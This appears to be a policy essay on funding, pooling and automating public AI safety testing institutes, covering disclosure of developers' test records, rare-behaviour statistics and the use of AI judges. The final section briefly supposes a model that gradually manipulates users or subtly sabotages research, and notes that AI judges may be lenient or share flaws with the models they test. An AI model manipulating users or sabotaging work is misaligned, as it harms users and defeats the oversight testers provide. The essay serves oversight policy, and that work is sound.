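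IFP's $84 million would come to $14 million each if divided equally among the six companies whose executives signed the White House document in September. The money should go through a public fund, for the same reasons that a levy on food companies should. Free use of a company's models is riskier than cash because the company may be able to withdraw it. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models, while the government is investing £100 million. The lab will look for biological threats, so the conflict of interest is limited, but the same arrangement would be a poor way to fund an institute that tests the two companies' models.

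More funding would not solve every problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agrees that the US centre could use more money, but he told Congress that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop.

One institute could lead on cyber attacks and another on biology, but the US centre shows why every field needs a second institute. The centre lost a director within days of hiring him in April, and Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the government planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials. The centre was still testing models in the summer, but if the network had relied on it alone for chemical weapons tests, other countries could have lost access to the results.

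Compulsory disclosure of full test records gives an authority a lot of evidence at almost no cost, because the developer has already paid for the tests. The authority can rescore the transcripts, rerun a few tests and spend its money on what the company left out. Final scores alone are not enough for this. Hugging Face describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists all paying for overlapping tests because hardly anyone publishes the individual runs.

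Voluntary disclosure has limits. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to staff, training data and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. That may be a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect trade secrets. Governments should require developers to hand over complete records of their safety tests, including abandoned tests.

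### Can AI do the testing?

AI systems could do part of the testers' work, but so far they are much better at some parts than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training or evaluation. The company warns that these rates also depend on which tasks its staff choose to give the agents.

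METR asked models to do the harder task of designing new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This could change quickly, since the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and the autumn. For now, people still have to design useful tests, though AI can help run them and read the results.

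This limits how much a public tester can gain. IFP's plan has $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field, so development takes about 64% of the two together. If AI makes the rest s times faster and does nothing for development, the overall gain is:

**1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ s)**

If AI makes running tests five times as fast, the same staff can do 1.4 times as much work. Even if AI ran the tests instantly, they could do less than 1.6 times as much. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If the need for new tests grows as fast as the models improve, public testers who automate only the running of tests will probably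 fall behind.

Automation widens the gap in the number of tests, but not necessarily in their design, which company evaluators also find difficult. Developers can use their best models before anyone else, and at cost. If the UK institute gave 100 technical staff as many agents as the median OpenAI researcher uses, it would pay about $60 million a year at list prices, roughly two thirds of its funding. It may also be unable to give secret tests to an agent that runs on a developer's computers. Models the institute can download would keep the tests secret but may be less capable.

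Testers also need to be able to trust the AI they use. In the agents exercise, AI judges were usually too lenient, and a model from the company under test might share the weaknesses it is supposed to find. Institutes should therefore use models from at least two other developers, in addition to the human checks the Network already recommends.

Better statistics can save some money without these risks. AISI describes adaptive testing, in which the tester keeps repeating the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops when the estimate is precise enough. A fixed number of repetitions wastes runs on tasks that the model always solves or always fails.

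### Number of tests

Public testers cannot run as many tests as companies do, even by pooling. A tester needs about 30,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000. At $85 each, those runs would cost $2.5 million, a sixth of the US centre's funding for 2026. A developer can run them more cheaply and may also see the behaviour in its records of customer use.

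Like the medicines laboratories, an AI network should leave most of the repetitive testing to the companies, and it should check their records.

### Repeating the tests that matter

A network could probably repeat any test that an important decision depends on. The UK institute already has the staff and money to repeat some cyber tests. The long test in the pooling example would cost a second tester less than $1 million, even if that tester built its own tasks, and Britain alone could afford several such tests a year.

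The network would also need a right of access to the model, the developer's settings and enough tokens to reach the same result. A joint team could combine the EU's legal power to demand access with British and American experience, but Britain and the United States would have to agree to lend their experts.

Repeating a test also achieves little if nobody has to consider the result. Transformer reports that the US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but that its findings had little influence on the decision.

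### Finding what the company missed

In this respect, a public tester has the best chance of making up for its size. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. The institute is much smaller than either company, but it found problems important enough for them to report.

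This does not show what share of the remaining problems the institute found, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many there are. The institute also found them in computer security, where an agent can quickly check whether an attack has worked. A model that gradually manipulates its users or does subtly bad research would be much harder to catch.

Ten institutes would add little here if they all ran the same approved tests, but they could notice quite different things if each spent some time on its own ideas. Even a small institute might contribute something the others lack, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks. A pool should therefore use part of what it saves on common tests to pay for work that no developer or other institute has proposed.
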